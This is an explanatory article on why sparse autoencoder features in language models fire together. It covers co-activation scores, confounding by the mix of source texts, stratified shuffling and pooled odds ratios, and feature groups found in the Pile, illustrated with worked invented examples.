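# Co-activation of interpretable features and confounding by the input distribution

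## Sparse features and the reasons they fire together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into interpretable parts called features. A large SAE has tens of thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of dogs or legal prose. Researchers often group features that fire together, meaning they are active on the same stretch of text, and treat the groups as evidence of how the model organizes its concepts.

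Features can fire together because of patterns in the texts themselves. Programming forums contain both questions and code, so a feature for questions and a feature for code will tend to fire together on any corpus with many forum pages, whether or not the model links them. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Here the confounder is usually the context, meaning the kind of text, and its strength depends on the input distribution, the mix of texts on which the researchers collected the activations.

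### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers that update them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of computation in these layers. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within one token position, and attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so after a few layers the vector at "bank" can contain information about a river or loan mentioned earlier.

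The individual numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret. Many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and encodes each concept as a combination of them, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. An SAE offers a larger dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is much larger than $d$:

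$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one direction for each feature:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts both steps to minimize a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error trains the SAE to keep the information in $x$. The second term penalizes activation, so only a few features fire on any token. A large $\alpha$ gives a short description that loses information, while a small one gives an accurate description with too many active features to interpret.

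A toy case has $d = 2$ and four features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions with a bias of −0.1 each, and the decoder has no bias. For $x = (3, 2)$, the encoder's sums are 2.9, 1.9, −3.1 and −2.1, and ReLU turns them into $f = (2.9, 1.9, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns (2.9, 1.9). The squared error is 0.02, the penalty with $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.48, and the loss is 0.50. Two of the four features fire. Real dictionaries are far sparser. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which 41 on average were active on a token.

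An SAE produces feature directions and activation values, and the features are labeled afterward. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used labels that a language model wrote after seeing ten phrases on which a feature fires and ten on which it does not. Such a label summarizes texts and does not record what the larger model does with the feature. The directions also depend on the data, because an SAE has more trouble recovering features that co-occur strongly, as *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found on synthetic data.

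### Counting joint firing

Measuring co-activation requires choosing the activation above which a feature counts as firing and the unit of text within which two features count as firing together. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 1 and counted within blocks of 256 tokens. Jiang and colleagues counted within whole documents. In a long unit, features that respond to different words on the same subject can count as firing together, but if the unit is a single token, both features must fire on that token.

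The count also depends on phrasing. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, fed models short sentences about an object and then added up to five compatible adjectives, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", for example. Typically between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun stopped firing, even though the sentence still mentioned the same object. A table of joint firing therefore records how the dictionary responds to particular wordings, which only approximates which concepts are present.

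For any two features, the counts fit in a table with two rows and two columns. Here is an invented one for features A and B over 1,000 blocks of text:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A silent | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If A and B were independent, they would fire together in about 100 × 200 / 1,000 = 20 blocks, but they fire together in 80. Several scores measure this excess. In what follows, $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both fire, $n_{10}$ the number in which only A fires, $n_{01}$ the number in which only B fires, and $n_{00}$ the number in which neither fires.

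The phi coefficient compares the cells in which the features agree with those in which they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{62{,}400 - 2{,}400}{120{,}000} = 0.50$$

Jaccard similarity is the share of joint firings among the blocks in which at least one of the two fires:

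$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{80}{220} \approx 0.36$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) starts from the ratio of observed to expected joint firing, here 80 to 20. It takes the logarithm and divides by the largest value that the logarithm could reach for a pair with this rate of joint firing:

$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\big(p_{AB}/(p_A\,p_B)\big)}{-\ln p_{AB}} = \frac{\ln 4}{-\ln 0.08} \approx 0.55$$

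NPMI is 1 when the features fire only together, 0 when they are independent, and it approaches −1 when they never meet.

Pearson correlation needs more than the table, because it uses the strength of each activation. With $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the activations of A and B in unit $t$, and bars for their averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

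If one replaces every activation with 1 for firing and 0 for silence, $r$ becomes phi.

The corpus affects these scores differently. Suppose someone adds 9,000 blocks of unrelated text on which neither feature fires. Jaccard similarity remains 0.36, phi rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and NPMI rises from 0.55 to 0.76. A cutoff such as "NPMI above 0.6" would exclude the pair in the small corpus and include it in the large one, even though the features themselves have not changed.

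### Four explanations of a high score

In a sample of 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources, Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers fired in the same documents as features for software. The explanation they found was shared context, since the documents were discussions in the style of StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content. Features for biographies and category labels also fired together, because Wikipedia articles contain both. If shared context fully explains the correlation between question-and-answer features and software features, the correlation should weaken when the corpus also includes cooking and gardening forums. Most of it should also disappear within StackExchange alone, since mixing sources can create a correlation that exists in none of them.

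On a smaller scale, two features can fire together because they respond to the same token. One feature might respond to programming languages and another to Indonesian islands, and both might fire on the word "Java". Their correlation should persist in every kind of text where "Java" is common, so measuring within one context would not remove it. It should disappear when an editor replaces the word with "Python" or "Sumatra". Jiang and colleagues report real pairs that co-occur in documents mostly because they fire on the same token or on neighboring ones. In some of these pairs a rare token triggers both features, and in others two poorly chosen labels hide a single concept. They treat such pairs as trivial and filter them out, which makes sense for people who want to learn about a dataset. For people who want to map a model, it is useful to separate the two cases, because the poorly labeled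 pairs reflect how the dictionary represents a concept, while the rare-token pairs may reflect a single word.

In joint encoding, two or more features together represent one quantity. Suppose a model places years along a curve in its activation space, and the SAE covers the curve with features that each respond to a thirty-year stretch. A mention of 1925 will then activate both the feature centered on 1915 and the feature centered on 1935. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes this structural co-activation, among features that cover the same curve or surface, from the co-occurrence of concepts that appear together in data. It warns that raw counts confound the two. Features that fire on almost every input make the counts even harder to interpret, since they co-activate with every other feature.

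Changing the corpus should not change the overlap of the two year features, since both should fire on a date in the 1920s whether it appears in a newspaper, a novel or a table. Their overall co-activation score can still change, because a corpus with few such dates has few tokens on which both can fire. Features that jointly encode something can also have a low score. For example, the features for 1815 and 1935 belong to the same curve but may never fire on the same token.

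The remaining possibility is that one feature directly affects the other, so that changing the first feature's activation changes the second's through the model's computation. A feature in an early layer might fire on an opening quotation mark and feed a feature in a later layer that fires on the words inside the quotation. A corpus with more dialogue would make both fire more often, and a corpus with other signs of quoted speech might activate the later feature without the earlier one, so the pair's co-activation score also depends on the corpus. A firmer prediction is that, wherever the earlier feature does drive the later one, setting the earlier one to zero while the model runs should weaken the later one, whatever the source of the text. Because the two features fire on different tokens, counting co-activation on single tokens would miss the pair altogether.

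All four explanations allow the raw score to change with the corpus, so a changed score does little to distinguish between them. Researchers can learn more by holding the context, the word or the encoded quantity fixed and checking whether the association remains. More than one explanation can also be true of the same pair. For example, two features may encode the same quantity and also fire together more often because both respond to text from a common source.

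### Why features of one layer cannot drive each other

Many co-activation maps use a single SAE on a single layer, and for such maps the direct relation drops out. Two features $i$ and $j$ of that SAE have, at a given token, the activations

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are rows of the encoder matrix. The SAE reads both from the same vector $x$, and neither activation appears in the formula for the other. Whatever made them rise together happened earlier, in the computation that produced $x$. The same holds for two tokens of a fixed text: attention at one layer works on vectors from the layer below, so a feature at layer 12 on one token cannot reach a feature at layer 12 on the next.

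Two effects that can look like exceptions come from the dictionary, not the language model. First, suppose a researcher removes feature $i$ by subtracting its scaled direction, $f_i d_i$, from $x$ and then runs the encoder again. The sum inside $f_j$ shifts by $-f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$ because of the angle between the two dictionary entries, without any step of the language model being run. Second, some SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to fire at once, and in these, as Bolik and colleagues point out, a newly active feature necessarily displaces another.

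A direct relation needs an earlier layer that feeds a later one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the simplest formula for it, using transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input. On one token, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (d_{earlier} \cdot w_{later})$$

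If the earlier feature has an activation of 2 and the product of the two features' directions is 0.3, the earlier feature adds 0.6 to the later one's input. The activation depends on the text but the product does not, so changing the corpus cannot create or remove the link that the product measures. Links between tokens do vary with the text, because they run through attention. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) handles them by freezing the attention computation at its values for one input and measuring how a feature at one layer and position affects another at a later layer and the same or a later position.

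### Groups, circuits and steering

How much the distinction matters depends on what the co-activations are used for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses them to group features. It records whether each feature fired on each sample of the SAE's training corpus, then scores every pair of features by a normalized mutual information computed from all four cells of the pair's contingency table. It keeps the top one percent of pairs and runs a community-detection algorithm on the resulting network. It then drops groups with fewer than four features and uses the remaining 814 unchanged in its later analysis. Correlations that arose from the sources of the training corpus will therefore carry over into statistics about other data.

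When the goal is to describe texts, co-activation caused by shared context may be exactly what one wants to measure. The sentence-level co-occurrence graph in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) places the content of different textbook chapters, such as inheritance and the endocrine system, in different regions, although it was not trained on chapter labels. Its edges show which features share a context, and a reader would be wrong to interpret them as steps in a computation.

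Circuit diagrams are meant to show such steps. *Circuit Tracing* uses attribution graphs, which trace the computation on a particular prompt through a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model. An edge in such a graph is a claim that one feature contributed to another, whereas an edge from a co-activation table shows only that the two fired in the same block. The co-activation edge has no direction, because all the scores above are the same for A with B as for B with A.

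Steering, which means raising or setting a feature's activation to change the output, can test the difference. If two features correlate only because of context, there is no reason to expect that steering one will produce the behavior associated with the other. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, wanted to correct an image-generating model's habitual choice of color for an object, and compared ways of choosing which features to intervene on. At an equal budget, intervening on features from an attribution graph, where every source feature lies in an earlier layer than its target, destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen by co-activation.

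## A constructed corpus: how mixing texts creates correlation

A constructed corpus can be used to check which scores and controls recover how much of the correlation between two features comes from the mix of texts, because that amount is known in advance, unlike in a real corpus.

Take 10,000 blocks of text, half code and half prose. Feature A fires on 40% of the code blocks and 2% of the prose blocks, and so does feature B. Within each kind of text the two are independent, so for someone who already knows that a block is code, learning that A fired on it does not help to predict whether B did. The expected counts are:

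| | Both fire | Only A | Only B | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Prose | 2 | 98 | 98 | 4,802 | 0 |
| All blocks | 802 | 1,298 | 1,298 | 6,602 | 0.22 |

Each feature fires on 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21 of all blocks. If the two were independent in the corpus as a whole, they would fire together on 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441 of the blocks. Their actual joint rate is

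$$0.5 \times 0.40^2 + 0.5 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0802$$

The difference, 0.0361, is the covariance of the two features. Dividing it by 0.21 × 0.79 gives a phi of about 0.22.

The correlation arises because about 95% of the blocks where A fires are code, and B fires often on code. As a result, B fires on 38% of the blocks where A fires but on only 21% of all blocks.

### Covariance within and between kinds of text

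The law of total covariance divides a covariance into a part that exists within groups and a part that exists only between them. Let $Z$ be the kind of text, and let $A$ and $B$ equal 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it is silent. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(A,B \mid Z)\big] + \mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid Z],\, \mathbb{E}[B \mid Z]\big)$$

The expectation of $\mathrm{cov}(A,B \mid Z)$ is the average covariance inside code and inside prose, which is zero here. The other term measures whether the firing rates of A and B rise and fall together from one kind of text to another. With two kinds of text and a share $s$ of code, it equals

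$$s(1-s)\,(a_{code}-a_{prose})(b_{code}-b_{prose}) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.38 \times 0.38 = 0.0361$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the firing rates of the two features. The whole covariance therefore lies between the strata, as statisticians call such groups. The product also shows that a context creates correlation only if it shifts the rates of both features. If B fired equally often in code and prose, the mix could not make it correlate with A, however strongly A preferred code.

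Now suppose the corpus contains a different share of code, while the model, the SAE and the firing rates within each kind of text stay the same. The table adds pointwise mutual information (PMI), the unnormalized form of NPMI, in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| Share of code | Covariance | Phi | PMI (bits) | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.013 | 0.24 | 2.28 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
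| 90% | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Reducing code from 50% to 10% of the corpus cuts the covariance by almost two thirds, barely changes phi and more than doubles PMI. PMI rises because code is now rarer, so two features that both depend on it fire together far more often than expected from their low overall rates. In the extreme case, where two features fire only in one context and independently within it, PMI equals $\log_2(1/s)$ whatever their firing rates, where $s$ is the context's share of the corpus. For a context that makes up 1% of the corpus, PMI is 6.6 bits.

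This sensitivity helps when searching for small, unusual subsets of data. Jiang and colleagues added ten generated texts, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, to 990 texts from the Pile, and a search for pairs with high NPMI and dissimilar labels found the planted combinations. But a researcher who wants to map a model can expect the same search to turn up many pairs that share only a rare source. The drawback of Jaccard similarity is that it has no fixed value for independence. In pure code, for example, it would be 0.25 even though A and B are independent there.

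### Simpson's paradox

Mixing can also hide or reverse an association. Suppose the firing rates stay the same, but A and B fire together on only 10% of code blocks and never in prose. Something like this could happen in an SAE that caps the number of active features. Independence would give an overlap of 16% in code, so the features are negatively correlated there, with a phi of −0.25. In prose, phi is −0.02. Over the whole corpus, however, they fire together on 5% of blocks, more than the 4.41% expected under independence, and phi is +0.04.

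The law of total covariance explains the change of sign. The average covariance within strata is −0.0302, the covariance between strata is still +0.0361, and the sum is +0.0059. The two parts would roughly cancel if the corpus were 58% code, and at 90% the negative part would dominate, giving a phi of −0.18. The sign of the overall association therefore depends on how much code the corpus's compiler chose to include.

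The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The entry calls the special case with no association inside any group Yule's association paradox, and the original code and prose corpus is an instance of it. In the entry's example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before.

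Full reversals seem to be uncommon. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put their probability in randomly drawn tables at 3% or less. But a dictionary with 16,000 features has 128 million pairs, so even a rare pattern could occur in many of them. Pooling can also give an association the right sign but the wrong size, and this milder distortion doesn't require a special arrangement of rates.

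### Token types as strata

The same arithmetic applies to single words. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is "Java", and that features C and D each fire on 90% of these tokens and on 0.1% of all others, independently within each group. Phi is then zero within each group, but the rare "Java" tokens raise it to about 0.43 over all tokens, nearly twice the value in the code and prose corpus.

Many features respond to particular tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features at layer 8 of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, responded to at least one token shown by itself. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used a stricter definition, which required one word and its variants to dominate the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly. Only 1.48% of the features in the smallest GPT-2 met it. The two figures are compatible if most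 features that respond to isolated tokens respond to many different ones. In that case, a researcher cannot deal with token cues by deleting a short list of single-word features and has to compare activations within each token type.

Such a comparison works only if the features vary within the type. If C and D both fired on every "Java", the stratum would contain no tokens where either was inactive, so phi would be undefined there.

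### Pooling the strata

With two kinds of text a researcher can simply report two values of phi. A corpus with hundreds of sources calls for a summary. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, proposed one that remains in wide use. It builds on the odds ratio, $n_{11}n_{00}/(n_{10}n_{01})$, which is 1 for independent features, above 1 for features that tend to fire together and below 1 for features that avoid each other. Their formula adds up the numerators and denominators over all strata $k$, after dividing each by the stratum's number of blocks, $T_k$:

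$$R = \frac{\sum_k n_{11,k}\,n_{00,k}/T_k}{\sum_k n_{10,k}\,n_{01,k}/T_k}$$

In the original corpus, the code blocks contribute 800 × 1,800 / 5,000 = 288 to the numerator and 1,200 × 1,200 / 5,000 = 288 to the denominator. The prose blocks contribute about 1.9 to each, so $R$ is 1. The crude odds ratio, from the bottom row of the table of counts, is 3.1. In the version where the features activate together less often than chance within a text type, the crude ratio is 1.2 and $R$ is 0.33.

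Nearly all of this evidence comes from code. The prose blocks make up half the corpus, but they hardly affect the result because A and B fire on so few of them. A reader who sees only $R$ could wrongly conclude that the finding applies to text in general.

Stratifying can also strengthen an association. Mantel and Haenszel compared women who smoked more than a pack of cigarettes a day with women who had never smoked. The crude relative risk of certain lung cancers was 7.1, and it rose to 10.7 when they stratified by age and occupation. Controlling for context could therefore raise a co-activation score above its raw value.

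A single pooled figure also hides differences among the strata. Two features might fire together more often than expected in code and less often than expected in prose, and $R$ could still come out near 1. Mantel and Haenszel thought it was usually untenable to assume a constant relative risk across strata, and their significance test works best when the association has the same direction in every stratum. The values for the larger strata are worth publishing next to the pooled one.

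### Shuffling within strata

A researcher can test whether an association exceeds chance by comparing it with shuffled data. The researcher leaves B's values in place and randomly shuffles A's ones and zeros among the code blocks and, separately, among the prose blocks. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled corpora that score at least as high as the real one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this shuffle is valid when the confounder has discrete, known values. If A and B are independent among blocks that share a value, every pairing of their records within that group is equally likely, so the real pairing can be compared with the shuffled ones. The shuffle preserves each feature's firing rate in each context, and therefore the correlation that comes from mixing contexts.

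An unrestricted shuffle, which moves A's values freely between code and prose, gives an average of about 441 joint firings, with a standard deviation of 17. The real count of 802 is about 22 standard deviations higher, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a link. But shuffling within strata gives an average of 802, which matches the real count. In the version where the features fire together less often than chance within strata, the real count is 500. That is 3.6 standard deviations above the unrestricted average and almost 18 below the stratified one.

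Two neurons can fire together merely because both respond to what the animal sees, so neuroscientists have long used this control. To apply it, they usually show one stimulus many times. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information*, a study of the primate retina, randomly reordered each cell's responses across repeats of the same stimulus. This removed the noise correlations, which link cells within a single trial, and preserved the correlations that the stimulus induces. *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* applied the same kind of shuffle to neurons in the visual cortex, after subtracting each neuron's average response to the stimulus. The correlations that remained after shuffling scattered around zero.

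A related method, the shift predictor, estimates how much of a correlation comes from the stimulus and subtracts it. *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* paired one neuron's activity around a given twitch with another neuron's activity around all the other twitches. Any correlation in these mismatched pairs must come from what the twitches have in common. The study subtracted this correlation from the raw correlation and attributed the remainder to interactions between the neurons.

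The analogy with SAE features is imperfect. A brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, whereas a language model that reads the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so shuffling repeats of one text would change nothing. Researchers therefore have to treat different texts from the same context as repeats, but those texts also differ in topic, author and vocabulary. An association that survives the shuffle may come from a finer context that two code blocks share rather than from an interaction inside the model.

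### Why whole documents must move together

The counts above treat each block as an independent draw. Tokens from the same document are far from independent, because a feature for legal prose may fire on hundreds of tokens in a contract and on none in a recipe. Shuffling single tokens breaks up these runs, so the shuffled scores vary much less than they should.

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One feature fires on every token of ten documents, and another fires on every token of ten documents chosen independently. By chance, the two sets share two documents, so the features fire together on 2,000 tokens, where independence predicts 1,000. Shuffling individual tokens gives the joint count a standard deviation of about 28, so the result appears to be 35 standard deviations above chance. But the corpus has only 100 independent units, its documents. Two randomly chosen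 sets of ten documents share at least two about 26% of the time, and a shuffle that keeps each feature's activations within a document together gives this same probability.

Neuroscience has a notorious version of this mistake. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes Guido Meijer's satirical 2021 report that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Firing rates and prices both drift slowly, so successive measurements repeat much of the same information, and a test that treats each one as new evidence finds many spurious correlations. One remedy in the article is to swap entire behavior traces between recording sessions, which corresponds to swapping whole documents within a stratum.

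Work on SAEs has begun to treat the document as the unit of analysis. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starts on the same data and computes margins of error by resampling documents. It also separates two sources of difference between contexts that a comparison of raw scores would mix: how much activation each feature contributes, and changes in co-activation.

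### Where stratification fails

All of these methods depend on the labels. Suppose that the code blocks come equally from web pages and from scientific software, and that A and B each fire independently on 80% of the web blocks and on none of the scientific ones. Their rate over all code is still 40%, but they now fire together on 32% of code blocks, and phi within code is 0.67. Someone who stratified by code and prose would find a strong association in the code stratum and might take it for a property of the model, when it comes from mixing two kinds of code, just as the original correlation came from mixing code and prose. Unless researchers edit the texts, they have to guess which further distinction to label.

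Neuroscience experiments that repeat a stimulus turned out to have such a hidden context. In *Active sensing explains cortical variability and improves visual information*, Ressmeyer, Rowley and colleagues (2026) tracked the tiny eye movements of marmosets as they viewed repeated flashes of natural images. These movements accounted for nearly all of the shared variability in the visual cortex that the average response to the image had left unexplained. Because the eyes moved, the same image on the screen produced a different image on the retina in each trial, and what looked like noise shared by the neurons was largely a response to this changing input.

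Finer strata reduce this risk but leave less data in each stratum. Mantel and Haenszel noted this trade-off with age. Within a broad age band, patients with some cancers are older on average than other people, so age still confounds the comparison, but one-month bands would contain too few patients and healthy people to compare. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies the same trade-off for shuffling. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Kim and colleagues (2021) set out the procedure with bins fixed in advance. Based on their theory, they recommend about $n^{2/5}$ bins for $n$ observations, which gives 40 bins of 250 for 10,000 blocks.

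Chen and colleagues show that bins can be much smaller. Even bins of two reduce statistical power by at most a constant factor if the joint distribution of the two variables changes smoothly with the confounder. A researcher would pair each block with a very similar one and check whether A and B fire on the same block or on different ones. Only pairs in which each feature fires exactly once are informative. In the invented corpus, about 576 of the 2,500 code pairs meet this condition but only 4 of the 2,500 prose pairs do, so testing features that rarely fire requires a far larger corpus.

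The smoothness condition is necessary. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that if a test limits false positives for every continuous distribution with no conditional link, it can do no better than chance at detecting real links. Unlike age, kinds of text have no natural scale on which neighbors are similar, so a researcher who pairs blocks by some measure of similarity is assuming that the measure captures whatever makes both features fire.

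Stratifying by some labels can hide a real causal link between features. For example, an early feature might fire on the Python keyword "def" and raise a signal for Python in the middle layers, which then activates a late feature for indentation. If a researcher sorts blocks by a classifier that reads the middle layers, the early and late features can become independent within each stratum, even though one drives the other. The classifier measures a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mediator and a common cause can produce the same statistical patterns, so only knowledge of the causal order can determine whether to stratify. Labels from outside the model, such as the website a text came from, avoid this problem, but holding other features of the dictionary fixed can cause it.

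Joint encoding creates a similar difficulty. If a researcher groups texts by exact year, most of the association between two overlapping year features disappears, because the grouping holds constant the quantity they both encode. It would be wrong to conclude that the association was an artifact of context.

Choosing texts by the features themselves can create an association from nothing. Let two independent features each fire on 20% of 1,000 texts. Both fire on 40 texts, each fires alone on 160, and 640 trigger neither. If a researcher discards those 640 as uninteresting, phi among the remaining 360 is

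$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 0 - 160 \times 160}{200 \times 160} = -0.8$$

Every text in this selection activates at least one of the two features, so when one is inactive the other must be active. A different selection rule, which keeps all 40 texts with both features and a random tenth of the rest, produces the opposite sign, with a phi of +0.51. Mantel and Haenszel describe this pattern in hospital data, where two unrelated diseases can appear associated because people who have both are more likely to need admission. A corpus built from the passages that most strongly activate a set of features carries the same risk, and stratifying it by source afterward does not restore the texts that the selection left out.

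## The Pile: feature groups that follow the source of the text

Every document in the Pile is labeled with its source, so researchers can check how closely groups of co-activating features follow the sources. Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled the corpus from 22 subsets to train language models (*The Pile*, 2021). The subsets include a general web crawl (Pile-CC), GitHub code, court opinions, biomedical papers, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, and European Parliament proceedings.

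The size of each source depends on whether one counts text or documents. Gao and colleagues list each subset's total text size and average document length, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of documents.

| Subset | Share of text | Share of documents | Expected documents in a random 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 18.1% | 24.7% | 12,350 |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | 14.0% | 7,000 |
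| PubMed Abstracts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 7,000 |
| GitHub | 7.6% | 8.5% | 4,270 |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | 8.1% | 4,060 |
| ArXiv | 9.0% | 1.1% | 570 |
| European Parliament | 0.7% | 0.06% | 30 |
| Ubuntu chat | 0.9% | 0.01% | 5 |

Stack Exchange and Wikipedia documents are short, so a study that samples whole documents, or one passage per document, gives these sources far more weight than their share of the Pile's bytes.

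### Groups from joint firing

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 Pile documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded which features fired at layer 12. They used at most 1,024 tokens of each document, so no document supplied more than four of their 256-token blocks. They computed phi for every pair of features from counts of how often the two fired together.

They then grouped the features by spectral clustering. This method treats the features as nodes in a network, where a higher phi means a stronger link, and divides the network so that most of the strong links stay inside a group. The researcher chooses the number of groups beforehand, and the method returns that many even if the network has no natural break.

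With two groups, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the English half split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers, while the code and mathematics group stayed mostly intact. Li and colleagues also tried Jaccard similarity and three other measures of joint firing, and found a code and mathematics group with all four.

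They described the groups using a separate run on 10,000 documents. For each block, they noted which group had the largest proportion of its features firing, then tallied the results by Pile subset. Their examples for the dialogue group are chat comments and parliamentary proceedings. A random draw of 10,000 documents would contain about one Ubuntu chat log and six European Parliament documents, so those two examples may be based on very few texts. The tallies for GitHub or Stack Exchange would cover hundreds of documents or more.

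The groups follow the sources closely enough that the mix of sources might explain them entirely. Suppose that within each subset every feature fires independently of every other. Let $p_z$ be the share of blocks that come from subset $z$, $a_{iz}$ the firing rate of feature $i$ in those blocks, $\bar a_i$ its rate in the whole corpus, and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{\bar a_i(1-\bar a_i)}$. For two different features,

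$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\sum_z p_z\,(a_{iz}-\bar a_i)(a_{jz}-\bar a_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

If there are only two subsets, code and prose, this reduces to $u_i u_j$, where $u_i$ is positive for a feature that fires more often on code and negative for one that fires more often on prose. Phi is then positive for two features that favor the same subset and negative for two that favor different subsets. The phi values therefore divide the features cleanly into two groups, even though no two features are associated within a source. With 22 subsets, the features' preferences can vary along as many as 21 independent dimensions, which is more than enough for a third group.

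### What a 256-token block counts

A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, will appear in

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 0.23$$

or 23% of blocks. Two unrelated features of this kind meet on only one token in a million but share about 5% of blocks. Real features tend to fire in runs, which concentrates the same number of firings in fewer blocks, but the overlap is still much larger than it would be on single tokens.

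Phi corrects for this overlap by subtracting the 5% of blocks that two independent features would be expected to share. Block length matters more when the corpus mixes different kinds of text. For example, in a corpus that is half code and half prose, two features might each fire on 0.5% of code tokens and 0.01% of prose tokens, independently within each kind of text. The table shows how their phi depends on the counting unit.

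| Counting unit | Code units with the feature | Prose units with the feature | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 256 tokens | 72% | 2.5% | 0.52 |
| 1,024 tokens | 99% | 10% | 0.81 |

The shared preference for code is barely detectable on single tokens. But a block gives each feature 256 chances to fire, so a small difference in the firing rate per token becomes a large difference in the rate per block.

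Li and colleagues chose a length of 256 tokens to find features that fire together in a document and not only on the same token. The length suits that purpose, but it also makes their scores very sensitive to the kind of document. Repeating the analysis on single tokens might give quite different groups.

### What 954 standard deviations rule out

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features that fire together also have similar directions in the dictionary. They called groups of features that fire together "lobes", by analogy with functional regions of the brain, which are made of neighboring neurons. Their null hypothesis was that the members of a group are scattered uniformly through activation space, and they tested it in two ways.

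For one test, they clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, without using any text. They compared these clusters with the co-activation groups using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. As a chance baseline, they randomly permuted the labels of the cosine clusters. The real score was 954 standard deviations away from the permuted scores.

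For the other test, they trained a logistic regression, a statistical classifier, to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction. They trained it on 80% of the features and measured its accuracy on the rest, giving each group equal weight. For comparison, they replaced the real directions with random ones of the same length. The classifier did better on the real directions by 74 standard deviations.

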